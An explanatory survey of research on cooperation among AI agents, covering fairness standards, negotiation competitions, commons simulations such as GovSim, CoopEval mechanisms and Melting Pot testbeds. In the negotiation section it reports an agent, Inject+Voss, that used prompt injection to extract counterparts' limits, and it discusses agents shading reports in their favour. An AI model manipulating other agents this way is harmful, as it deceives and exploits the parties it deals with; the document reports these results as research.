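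The researchers trained agents with two methods that usually produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even between agents from separate training runs. In learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), each agent adjusts its policy partly to influence how the other learns. In approximate Markov tit-for-tat, an agent learns one policy that maximises a chosen welfare function and another that punishes its partner, and it switches to the second when it detects that the partner has defected.

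With LOLA, pairs that had trained together averaged 2.69 and 1.34 in Bach or Stravinsky, but pairs from separate runs averaged only 1.30 and 0.70. Some runs had settled on Bach, others on Stravinsky and others on alternating. For tit-for-tat, the researchers chose the welfare function themselves. Some agents maximised the sum, while others maximised the sum minus a penalty for inequality. The working draft gives these average payoffs:

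| Pair of agents | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both maximise the sum, trained together | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| Both maximise the sum, trained separately | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Both penalise inequality, trained together | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Both penalise inequality, trained separately | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One of each | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Separate training did almost no harm when the agents had the same standard. When the standards differed, the agents went to different concerts for the whole game and earned nothing, although each had learned to maximise a measure of the players' joint welfare. The result is this clear partly because, in the published version of the experiment, the researchers discarded agents that were supposed to maximise the sum but had learned the equal outcome instead.

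In a second game, disagreement about fairness could look like cheating. Two players collect coins on a grid. They have to collect "cooperation" coins together, and these are worth more to one player than to the other. Each "disagreement" coin goes to one player alone. Their combined payoff is highest if they collect only cooperation coins. An agent that penalises inequality expects the disadvantaged player to take a disagreement coin now and then as compensation. Tit-for-tat agents with a different standard of fairness sometimes classified such moves as defection and punished them.

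### Flexible standards

Stastny and colleagues then gave tit-for-tat agents a set of welfare functions instead of one. If such an agent notices that its partner is following a different welfare function, it picks again at random from its own set. It punishes only behaviour that it can't explain by a difference in welfare functions. In Bach or Stravinsky, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no function in common.

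Flexibility has a price, which is easiest to see in a simpler procedure from the working draft. Both agents announce which standards they would accept, and they follow one chosen at random from those on both lists. These are the payoffs in Bach or Stravinsky, with player 1 first:

| | Player 2 accepts only equality | Player 2 accepts both |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 accepts only the highest sum** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
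| **Player 1 accepts both** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

If player 2 is flexible, player 1 can raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by insisting on the highest sum. If player 1 is flexible, player 2 does better by insisting on equality. But if both insist, they get nothing. This has the structure of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. The procedure therefore replaces a dispute about fairness with a dispute about who should be flexible. In a common-interest task, an agent loses nothing by accepting every option, because it doesn't mind which one the partners choose.

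Stastny and colleagues state that neither side ends up worse off when an agent adds a standard to its list. That is true if the agent's partner is inflexible. But if the partner is flexible, the table shows player 1's payoff falling from 4 to 3 when player 1 adds equality.

Better training can't remove this trade-off entirely. Suppose each player insists on the standard it prefers, and each standard is an equilibrium when both players follow it. Player 1 then can't earn more than 2 on average, because otherwise it would gain by abandoning the equal outcome, and that outcome would not be an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, player 2 can't earn more than 1. The pair therefore gets at most 3 in total, compared with 5 at Bach or 4 at Stravinsky. To do better against a partner with a different standard, an agent has to use a policy that some partner could exploit.

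Developers could avoid the problem by agreeing on one welfare function before they train their agents. The working draft describes full agreement as unrealistic for complex systems and suggests looking for ways to coordinate that require developers to share little information. Developers who agreed to choose between standards at random might still disagree about what probability to give each one.

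### Agreeing on what the game is

Two agents can share a standard of fairness and still clash because they disagree about the facts. If both want the greatest total saving at the dock, but each estimates that its own lorry would save more by going early, both will claim the early slot.

In *Collaborative game specification*, Clifton (2021) simulates a version of Chicken in which each agent sees the payoffs with random errors. Both agents try to follow the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, but the errors can make them disagree about who should give way. When each agent relies on its own estimates, they collide a quarter of the time. Clifton proposes that the agents report their payoff estimates to each other, average them, and choose the best equilibrium of the combined game.

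When agents combine their reports, each has a reason to shade its own in its favour. To discourage this, an agent refuses to combine reports that differ by more than a set limit and goes back to its default policy. Some deals still fail because honest agents' estimates happen to be too far apart, and a cautious liar can stay within the limit. In the simulation, the limit was eight times the largest lie an agent could tell, so lies alone could never trigger a refusal. A stricter limit would deter more lying but reject more honest reports. Agents could use a better safeguard if they could verify parts of each other's models.

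A shared model may also be wrong. In Clifton's example, agents underestimate how often warning systems falsely report a nuclear launch. They might agree to keep their weapons on a sensitive trigger, wrongly believing that nobody will ever fire. Even an accurate model may have an equilibrium in which conflict sometimes occurs, for instance because one side carries out a threat to make its future threats credible.

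### Scores that barely differ

Language models can discuss fairness in words, which the agents in these simulations couldn't do. But a benchmark has to measure more than whether a negotiation looks competent. Zhu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *MultiAgentBench*, tested five models on six kinds of group task, including bargaining over shared resources. A language model graded the bargaining against a written rubric:

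| Model | Bargaining result | Coordination while bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 74.5 | 74.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.2 | 69.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.8 | 73.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.1 | 71.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71.7 | 72.0 |

On *MultiAgentBench*'s bargaining task, fewer than three points separate the best of the five models from the worst, and Llama 3.1 8B scored higher than the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. Scores on the benchmark's Werewolf task, which are rule-based, ranged from 12.6 to 36.3. The five models may have been equally good at bargaining, but it seems more likely that the rubric couldn't distinguish them. A single grade also doesn't show whether an agent helped to create a better deal or just took more of it. All five models are old, and the benchmark doesn't cover repeated bargaining between the same agents.

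### A negotiation competition

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) measured gains directly in a competition with 180,098 negotiations. People from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for agents, all of which ran on GPT-4o-mini. In a preliminary round, 254 agents bargained over the price of a used table. In the final, 197 agents bargained over a chair, an employment contract and a rental contract. In each round, every agent faced every other agent. The contracts covered several issues, so both sides could gain if each conceded on the issues it cared about less.

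GPT-4.5 rated each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (being friendly and understanding the other side's needs) and dominance (being firm and pushing for one's own interests). A prompt could score high on both. The table shows how much more an agent earned, on average, for every 50 extra points of warmth or dominance. "Unclear" means the difference could easily be due to chance.

| Negotiation | Average earned | Warmth, all negotiations | Warmth, deals only | Dominance, all negotiations | Dominance, deals only |
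|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | $37 | +$6 | −$6 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Chair | $28 | +$3 | Unclear | +$3 | +$4 |
| Employment | 1,634 points | +112 | −33 | Unclear | +28 |
| Rental | 1,900 points | +226 | −90 | Unclear | Unclear |

Warm agents earned more overall because they reached more deals, even though they usually earned less from each deal. Between 25% and 37% of negotiations ended without agreement, depending on the scenario, so avoiding failure was worth a lot. Warm agents may have earned less per deal because they closed difficult deals that colder agents would have lost, not necessarily because they gave too much away.

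When the agents signed an employment contract, its total value averaged about 4,290 points and typically varied by only about 87. Most of the variation in joint gains therefore came from negotiations that ended without a deal.

Dominance helped agents claim more of the value in the chair negotiation, whether or not the analysis included failed negotiations. Vaccaro and colleagues also say that dominance led to more failed negotiations, but in their main analysis it had no clear effect on the chance of a deal in any of the four scenarios. Dominant agents did have longer conversations, and longer conversations failed more often.

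MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes the competition's best-known failure, an agent called "The Art of the Deal" whose prompt called for ruthless tactics. Other agents often walked away from it, so it claimed little value. It scored 100 for dominance but 0 for warmth, so its coldness rather than its dominance may have been the problem. "Therapist 2.0", which scored 85 for dominance and 95 for warmth, did well at reaching deals, creating value and claiming it. Its prompt instructed it to build rapport and then use everything it learned to get more from the deal.

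The effects of warmth are also small. Together, warmth and dominance explained about 1% or less of the variation in what agents earned in individual negotiations. Nobody assigned warmth at random, so warm prompts may also have been better in other ways. For example, one prompt that scored 0 on both scales just told the agent to be the worst negotiator possible. Participants seem to have expected toughness to work, since those who entered both rounds made their agents less warm and more dominant for the final.

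Careful preparation produced the best overall result. The winning agent, NegoMate, reasoned about its goals, its limits and the other side's priorities before it made an offer, and kept this reasoning hidden. It earned the most points in the contract negotiations, ranked in the top 1% for joint value and received the second-highest satisfaction ratings from its counterparts. Another agent, Inject+Voss, used prompt injection to learn what its counterparts would accept. It was among the best at claiming value but ranked in the bottom 12% for counterpart satisfaction.

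These results are better evidence about prompts than about the bargaining ability of language models. Every agent ran on the same model, which newer models have long since surpassed, and had instructions to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation. The competition also had no repeated negotiations, so agents couldn't develop a reputation for being fair or exploiting others.

Warmth may matter less when one side badly needs a deal. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh that a party with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating even with someone who treats it coldly (*The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*). Rejection can also be worth risking. *Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared people, language models and agents that update their beliefs by Bayes' rule in the same multiplayer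 bargaining games. The Bayesian agents gained the most, even though the other players often rejected their aggressive proposals. An agent loses little from a rejected proposal if it can make another one, but in the competition, an agent earned nothing from a negotiation that ended without a deal.

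## What does a social dilemma require of an agent?

Suppose Amber and Birch have agreed how to share the dock and that each lorry will leave within half an hour. Either firm could still gain by overrunning, because its crew could unload at an easier pace while the other firm waits. These are the payoffs for one morning, with Amber's first:

| | Birch leaves on time | Birch overruns |
|---|---|---|
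| **Amber leaves on time** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Amber overruns** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

These payoffs make the dock a Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known social dilemma. In a social dilemma, each agent gains by defecting (here, overrunning), but all lose if all defect.

In the Stag Hunt, by contrast, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, so the players only need confidence in each other. Confidence isn't enough at the dock, because Amber would gain by overrunning even if it were certain that Birch would leave on time. There is also no dilemma when an agent loses nothing by helping, as in Yadav and colleagues' information-sharing experiment.

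### Public goods and commons

In a public goods game, each of n players has one unit to keep or contribute. The game multiplies the contributions by k and divides the result equally among all the players. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, write a player's payoff as

k × (number of contributors) / n, plus 1 if the player kept its unit.

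With four players and k = 2, a contributed unit is worth 2 to the group but only ½ to the contributor. Each player gets 2 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does, but a lone free rider gets 2.5 while the others get 1.5. The game is a dilemma whenever k is between 1 and n.

In a commons problem, what the agents take now affects how much they can take later. Suppose five boats fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons, and the fish left at the end of each month double up to that limit. If each boat catches 10 tons, the remaining 50 grow back to 100. If one boat catches 15 while the others still catch 10, only 45 remain, and they grow to 90. To restore the stock, the boats have to catch 10 tons less in total the next month. If they share this cut equally, the boat that took extra gains 5 tons and gives up 2, while each of the others loses 2.

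Some group problems combine a dilemma with a coordination problem. In the collective risk game, a disaster happens unless at least m players contribute. A player whose contribution would reach the threshold does better by contributing, but every player would prefer to leave it to someone else.

### How future mornings can sustain cooperation

Cooperation can become rational when the firms meet repeatedly. Let δ be the discount factor, meaning how much a point tomorrow is worth today. It can also represent the probability that there will be another morning. Suppose Amber's agent leaves on time until Birch overruns once, and then overruns forever. If Birch always leaves on time, it earns

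3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ).

If it overruns, it earns 5 once and 1 on every later morning:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ / (1 − δ).

Leaving on time is at least as good when

3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, or δ ≥ 0.5.

When the discount factor is above 0.5, the threat of permanent retaliation makes cooperation strictly better for Birch. The threat is credible because neither firm can gain by being the only one to leave on time. But it is also an equilibrium for both firms to always overrun, so a high discount factor allows cooperation but doesn't guarantee it.

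The argument fails if both agents know when the game will end. They have no reason to cooperate on the last morning, whatever happened before it, so they gain nothing by cooperating on the morning before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier morning. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) gives language models a game with the same payoffs and tells them it will last ten rounds. Two selfish players who reasoned this way would defect in all ten, so a model that cooperates must have some other reason.

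Permanent retaliation also handles mistakes badly. If each firm accidentally overruns on 1% of mornings, the first mistake comes after about 50 mornings on average and ends cooperation for good. A gentler policy, tit for tat, starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. If both players use tit for tat, one mistake leads them to take turns defecting, and each averages 2.5 instead of 3.

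An agent can break this cycle by sometimes forgiving, but forgiving too often rewards defection. Suppose the agent ignores a defection with probability g. A patient counterpart that defects once and then cooperates earns 5 and then 3g on average, while one that cooperates both times earns 6. Defecting therefore earns more if g is above one third.

### The skills involved

To do well in social dilemmas, an agent needs several skills:

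- **Recognising the dilemma.** The agent has to tell a Prisoner's Dilemma from a Stag Hunt and a single meeting from a continuing relationship.
- **Restraint.** It has to pass up 5 today when that protects a long series of 3s.
- **Reciprocity and forgiveness.** Its cooperation has to depend on how others behave, without turning one accident into a feud.
- **Detecting free riders.** This is easy at the dock, where an overrun is visible, and hard in a group where agents see only the total contribution.
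- **Sanctioning.** Punishment usually costs the punisher something, so agents are tempted to leave it to others. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites research by Elinor Ostrom and colleagues, who showed that communities can preserve shared resources through monitoring and graduated sanctions.
- **Making and using commitments.** An enforced contract can replace trust, as the coded contracts in CT-Bench did when payment was delayed.

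### When defecting takes skill

In the games above, cooperating and defecting are single moves. In practice, each may take a long series of actions that an agent has to learn. *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017) called such situations sequential social dilemmas and studied two of them with agents trained by reinforcement learning.

In Gathering, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other from the game. Hitting the other agent earns nothing directly but leaves more apples for the shooter. Agents learned to coexist when apples were plentiful and to fire more often when apples were scarce. Agents with larger neural networks, which can carry out more complex strategies, fired more often at every level of scarcity. In Wolfpack, where agents hunt prey and must coordinate closely to catch it together, larger networks led to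 more cooperation.

This is likely because cooperation is the harder behaviour in only one of the games. Hunting together takes more skill than hunting alone, but in the other game, aiming at a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples. Extra capacity therefore helps an agent learn the harder behaviour when it is profitable, so a tester can't predict from general ability alone whether a stronger agent will cooperate more.

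### GovSim and its successors

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) turns the five-boat lake into a test for language models called GovSim, which also includes similar scenarios about a pasture and a polluted river. Each month, five agents privately choose their catches, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The stock collapses if it falls below 5 tons, and a group survives if its stock lasts 12 months.

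GPT-4o did best of the 15 models tested, but its groups survived in only 8 of 15 runs. Most of the smaller models exhausted the resource in the first month, so each agent earned about 20 tons instead of a possible 120 over the year. Communication reduced overuse by 21%. When a selfish newcomer joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, survival fell to 5 of 15 runs.

Piatti and colleagues attributed most failures to the models' inability to foresee the long-term effects of their catches. Survival improved when agents were prompted to consider what would happen if everybody acted as they did. Curvo and Dragomir (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, found that large models could sustain the resource with or without this prompt, while smaller ones failed without it. In mixed groups, stronger models could also lead weaker ones to fish more sustainably.

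Learning from its own rewards isn't enough to teach an agent restraint. In *Kant-Q* (2026), simple reinforcement-learning agents, each learning independently from its own catch, emptied the lake in the first month, even with a discount factor of 0.9.

Language models may struggle with coordination as well as greed. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in GovSim without communication. Total gains were 207 when agents tried to predict each other and 400 when each agent used the shared situation and its own assigned role to work out how to divide the catch. Part of the difficulty therefore seems to be agreeing on shares.

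In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents make their own rules for the fishery. The agents wrote laws as short programs, voted on them, and were then bound by them. A law could cap catches, impose penalties, move savings between agents or exile an agent. Each agent needed 7 tons a month and dropped out if it couldn't cover a shortfall from its savings. Eight models took part, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3.

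When the lake could feed everyone, 30 of 40 groups with laws lasted the year without anybody starving, compared with 21 of 40 without laws. This difference could be due to chance, given that Rehm ran six such comparisons. When the lake's capacity shrank until it could feed only four, laws made almost no difference (1 group in 40 against none). Extended reasoning and a stock of shared savings that agents could vote to distribute each raised the number to 11 in 40.

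The agents proposed sanctions but rarely adopted them. Laws that would exile a named agent made up 16.9% of proposals, but only 1.6% of those laws passed. Rehm then had models vote on one exile law in different forms. It passed 8% of the time when the ballot named the victim and 55% of the time when the exile would happen only in a later crisis. Reluctance to exile a colleague isn't necessarily a defect, but the result shows that the wording of a ballot can matter more than what the law does.

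### CoopEval

GovSim requires arithmetic, planning and conversation as well as cooperation. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, used much simpler games and varied the mechanism available to support cooperation. They chose four dilemmas:

- **Prisoner's Dilemma:** Both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. A lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0.
- **Public goods:** Three players decide whether to contribute, and the game multiplies contributions by 1.5.
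- **Traveler's Dilemma:** Two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both earn that amount. Otherwise, the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Each seller therefore wants to undercut the other slightly, which drives both down to 2.
- **Trust Game:** One player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. Both get 10 if they cooperate and 4 if they don't.

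The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They were instructed to maximise their own total points. In single rounds with no mechanism, the newer models defected almost every time, whether or not they used reasoning. Only GPT-4o cooperated often, about half the time in three of the games and about 20% of the time in the public goods game.

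The researchers then added each mechanism in turn. In *repetition*, the same players met again with probability 0.8 after each round and saw the last three rounds. By the same calculation, permanent retaliation sustains cooperation in this Prisoner's Dilemma when that probability is at least 0.5, so 0.8 is more than enough. In *reputation*, players changed partners each round and saw the new partner's record. An extended version also showed how that partner's former partners had behaved, so a player could tell unprovoked defection from punishment.

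In *mediation*, players could let a third party, the mediator, choose for them under a published rule. For example, the mediator might cooperate for both players if both delegate, but defect for a player who delegates alone. If the other player delegates, delegating then earns 2 and refusing earns at most 1.

In *contracting*, players could agree to payments that depended on their actions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if a defector has to pay the other player 2 points, cooperating always earns 2 and defecting always earns 1. For both mediation and contracting, the agents wrote the proposals themselves and voted on which to use.

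In the table, 0% is the average payoff when everybody defects and 100% is the average payoff when everybody cooperates. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which more successful models became more common.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7.2% | 2.1% |
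| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 58.7% | 99.2% |
| Reputation | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32.1% | not tested |
| Extended reputation | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 22.7% | not tested |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 69.5% | 100.0% |
| Contracting | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80.1% | 99.9% |

Contracting had the highest average, but repetition did better in the Trust Game. Repetition was much less effective in the public goods game, probably because a player that stops contributing to punish a free rider also harms the third player.

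Contracts divided the gains unequally. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 114% of the cooperative payoff under contracting because it also received payments from others, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56%. Claude's results varied widely, and Tewolde and colleagues describe the model as sometimes "overly nice".

All four mechanisms can support full cooperation in theory. Tewolde and colleagues prove that each mechanism can make an outcome an equilibrium if every player prefers it to an equilibrium of the original game. For repetition and reputation, further rounds must also be likely enough. The differences in the table therefore reflect how well the models used the mechanisms and how the researchers implemented them.

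The models had the most trouble using reputation. They cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. They also cooperated less when future rounds were more likely, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the models may have struggled because they had no way to agree on how to interpret a record.

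The researchers used the Stag Hunt as a comparison, and its results support the distinction between the two kinds of problem. With either form of reputation, the models averaged about 4.9 points out of 5, compared with 3.7 without a mechanism. Reputation was enough to give players confidence in each other, but it often failed to remove the temptation to defect.

The selection results are encouraging but cover only six models, so they don't show whether a new agent designed to exploit the mechanisms could succeed. Without a mechanism, selection can favour selfishness. Willis and colleagues instructed Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write either selfish or collective strategies as code. Players saw only how many others had cooperated, so they couldn't single out a free rider. When simulated users copied whoever earned more, larger groups ended up mostly selfish,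 with low total payoffs.

### Is defecting in a single round a fault?

CoopEval instructed models to maximise their own points, which were supposed to represent everything they cared about. Under those instructions, defecting in a single Prisoner's Dilemma is correct, and cooperation may even be a mistake. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that one action was always better but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

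Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view. *GT-HarmBench* counts an action as a failure if it doesn't maximise the players' total payoff. The researchers turned the Prisoner's Dilemma into 490 realistic stories. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival country makes the same choice. The 15 models cooperated 47% of the time on average, from 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98% for Claude Opus 4.5. When the researchers removed the stories and gave only the payoffs, the models chose the selfish action 91% of the time on average.

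Most models can therefore work out the selfish answer, and their behaviour in the stories depends largely on what else they consider. A minister's adviser, for example, could reasonably assume that the minister wants to avoid accidental wars as well as gain military advantage. Defecting in such a story may be a mistake even if it is correct in the same game without the story, because few users want an assistant to ignore everything except their score.

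There is also an argument for cooperating in the bare game when the counterpart is a copy. If both copies will make the same choice, the only possible outcomes at the dock are 3 each and 1 each. Some decision theories accept this reasoning, while others reject it because one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's. Tewolde reports that language models generally cooperate more when told that their counterpart is similar to them. But it made little difference whether the similarity score came from a meaningful test or an arbitrary one, so the models don't seem to apply the argument carefully.

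Calling defection a fault is less controversial when it harms the agent itself. *SODE* (2026) found that reasoning models in repeated games often calculated the payoff of a single turn and defected, which left them worse off. When encouraged to think about the long term, they cooperated more, and more steadily, with generous partners. Older models tended to err toward cooperation. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people do in the Prisoner's Dilemma and were especially forgiving. Testing whether an agent cooperates more when cooperation brings a higher payoff is better than measuring its overall rate of cooperation.

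### Reputation through gossip

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, tested this with a donation game. A donor can pay a cost c to give another player a larger benefit b. The two never meet again, and the donor becomes a recipient in the next round with somebody else. If donors help only players with a good reputation, helping costs c now and brings b one round later, so it pays when

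δb ≥ c, or δ ≥ c/b.

For this to work, future donors need to know how a player has behaved. In the gossip condition, each recipient posted a public message about the donor, in one of five tones that range from praise to harsh criticism. With a discount factor of 0.99, the models donated this often:

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
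| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, non-thinking | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

The models Zhu and colleagues classify as reasoning models (DeepSeek in thinking mode, o4-mini, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B) responded most consistently to incentives. They mostly stopped donating if they knew when the game would end, even with gossip, and generally donated less when the discount factor was lower. Some of the other models kept donating when it no longer benefited them.

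Gossip worked much better in Zhu and colleagues' study than reputation did in CoopEval, although the games, models and discount factors were different. One possible reason is that a message can include a judgement as well as a fact, which helps agents agree on who deserves help. When the researchers replaced the messages with a 0 or 1 without saying which was good, cooperation fell sharply. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) cites related theoretical work, in which reputation-based norms can break down when observers have different information about the same player.

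Gossip also helped agents punish free riders at little cost, since withholding a donation saves the donor money. When a player that always defected joined the group, the others gradually stopped helping it. In a harder test, two players always defected, praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. With most of the models, the agents still earned more than the two liars because they compared the accusations with their own experience.

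## How can a testbed vary the counterpart, and what does each kind reveal?

Zhu and colleagues put two liars into their gossip game and left the rules unchanged. Testers can change the players like this in almost any multi-agent task. It takes less work than building a new game world, and it still creates a different test, because what an agent should do depends on what the others do.

Each kind of counterpart has its own blind spots and costs:

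| Counterpart | What it tests | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the agent | Whether its behaviour works if everybody adopts it | Clashing conventions; exploitation by others | Almost nothing |
| Agents trained together | Whether training produced any teamwork | Private codes and fixed roles that fail with outsiders | Nothing beyond the training |
| Agents from separate training runs | Whether success depends on accidents of one run | Habits that the method gives to every run | A training run for each counterpart |
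| Other models | Whether skills survive a partner with different habits | Whether a low score comes from a mismatch or a weak partner | Usage fees, and new tests when models change |
| Scripted characters | One chosen response, such as resisting exploitation | Behaviour that nobody thought to script | Designers' time |
| Simulated people | Adapting to different temperaments | Whatever the simulator gets wrong about people | Many model calls, and checks against real people |
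| Real people | How the agent does with the people it will serve | Rare situations, because samples are small | Recruitment, pay and time |

Earlier results show why a testbed can't substitute one kind of counterpart for another. Other-play agents scored lower at Hanabi when paired with partners from separate training runs, and mixed teams in ALEM coordinated worse than teams of copies of the same agent.

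### How Melting Pot works

Melting Pot is a collection of game worlds that Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, built around a simple sum:

substrate + background population = scenario.

The substrate is the game's rules and physical world without the players. The background population is a set of agents that the tester supplies, known as bots. The agents under test are the focal population. A test has four steps:

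1. Developers train focal agents in the substrate, by any method and for as long as they like.
2. The tester fills some of the places in the game with focal agents and the rest with bots that the focal agents have never met.
3. They play. The focal agents get no further training, though they can react to what they see.
4. The tester averages the focal agents' rewards.

The result is the focal per-capita return:

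(1/m) × Σ cᵢ E[Rᵢ]

The sum covers all players. E[Rᵢ] is player i's expected total reward, cᵢ is 1 for a focal agent and 0 for a bot, and m is the number of focal agents. The bots' rewards don't count towards the score, but Leibo and colleagues recommend measuring them separately to see whether the focal agents harm others.

The mix of players determines the mode. In resident mode, focal agents outnumber bots, which shows whether the focal agents still cooperate when a few strangers are present. In visitor mode, bots are in the majority, and a focal agent often has to adopt their conventions. Some scenarios have equal numbers of each. In universalisation mode, the tester picks one focal agent and fills every place with copies of it. This differs from a game between agents that trained together, because those agents may have divided up the jobs. The contest in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities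 of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* applies the same idea of unfamiliar partners to language-model agents.

Leibo and colleagues illustrate the need for several modes with a company that makes self-driving cars. The company can't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic, so they have to drive well in both cases.

### A worked example at the dock

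Suppose eight firms use the dock, and each pair of firms shares it for ten mornings. The payoffs are the same as in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma (3 each for leaving on time, 1 each for overrunning, and 5 against 0 if only one overruns). These are the average payoffs per morning for three focal policies:

| Scenario | Always on time | Always overrun | Tit for tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalisation: eight copies | 3 | 1 | 3 |
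| Resident: six focal firms, two bots that always overrun | 2.14 | 1 | 2.4 |
| Visitor among seven bots that always overrun | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Visitor among seven bots that are always on time | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Visitor among seven bots that play tit for tat | 3 | 1.4 | 3 |

In the resident scenario, a firm that is always on time meets five others like itself and two that overrun, so it averages (5 × 3 + 2 × 0)/7 ≈ 2.14. Against an overrunning bot, tit for tat gets 0 on the first morning and 1 on each of the other nine, an average of 0.9.

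The unconditional cooperator ties for the best score when it plays with copies of itself, but it scores worst as a visitor among defectors. A tester who used only copies couldn't tell it apart from tit for tat.

A firm that overruns among punctual bots gets the highest score in the table, 5. The firm also lowers each bot's average from 3 to about 2.57, which the focal return doesn't measure.

### Making the bots

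Designers choose the behaviour they want, then reward a bot during training for matching events, such as picking up tokens that stand for "defect". This is much easier than the focal agents' task of learning from the raw picture and the game's own rewards. For more complicated behaviour, designers train a bot to pursue several simple goals and write a short program that switches between them. In Clean Up, where apples grow only if somebody keeps a river clean, one such bot cleans only while other players are cleaning.

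The bots also have to cope with focal agents they have never encountered, so designers train them alongside some agents that are likely to behave like future focal agents. Finally, the designers watch each candidate bot play 10 to 30 games with other bots and reject it if it doesn't behave as intended.

Designers can test a skill that no agent has yet learned. In one orchard world, two players have to guard separate entrances to a room and avoid stripping its trees. Learning agents rarely developed the trust this requires, so Leibo and colleagues penalised bots in training for crossing an invisible line down the middle of the room. Each bot learned to guard its own side and harvest it sparingly, which made it a good partner for any agent able to cooperate.

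Different characters call for different responses:

- **Altruists** in Clean Up spend their time on the river and rarely eat. A visitor scores most by eating apples and leaving the work to them.
- **Stubborn bots** in Bach or Stravinsky always choose the same concert, so a visitor has to go along with them even if it prefers the other one.
- **Conditional cooperators** may clean only if at least two others are cleaning. Two cleaners would usually be enough, but if one focal agent leaves, the bot leaves too. The group does best to accept three.
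- **Exploiters** in Chicken look for players who are preparing to give way and then play aggressively against them. A visitor can beat them by pretending that it will give way.

A scenario with very cooperative bots, such as the altruists, may test whether an agent spots an opportunity to free ride, so it doesn't necessarily reward cooperation.

### What the 2021 tests found

The first version of Melting Pot had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios, with 2 to 16 players. Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three reinforcement-learning methods, for a billion steps per agent. They also trained agents with a version of each method that maximised the group's average reward instead of the agent's own, except in games of pure conflict.

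Agents trained on group reward did worse overall. These are the raw scores for one of the methods, called OPRE:

| Game and company | Trained on own reward | Trained on group reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt, with training partners | 29.5 | 41.6 |
| Stag Hunt, visiting hare hunters | 26.4 | 2.4 |
| Stag Hunt, visiting stag hunters | 34.1 | 16.4 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, with training partners | 7.1 | 22.8 |
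| Prisoner's Dilemma, visiting unconditional cooperators | 28.2 | 5.5 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, visiting bots that retaliate after two defections | 46.8 | 7.5 |
| Clean Up, with training partners | 0.0 | 72.8 |
| Clean Up, visiting altruists | 330.6 | 290.7 |

Leibo and colleagues explain that agents trained on group reward had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. This fits the result among hare hunters but doesn't explain why the same agents also did badly among stag hunters and unconditional cooperators, which don't exploit anyone. Another likely cause is that training on the group's average reward gives an agent no incentive to earn points itself rather than leave them to others, while the test counts only the agent's own points. Consistent with this, bots earned more on average alongside agents trained on group reward.

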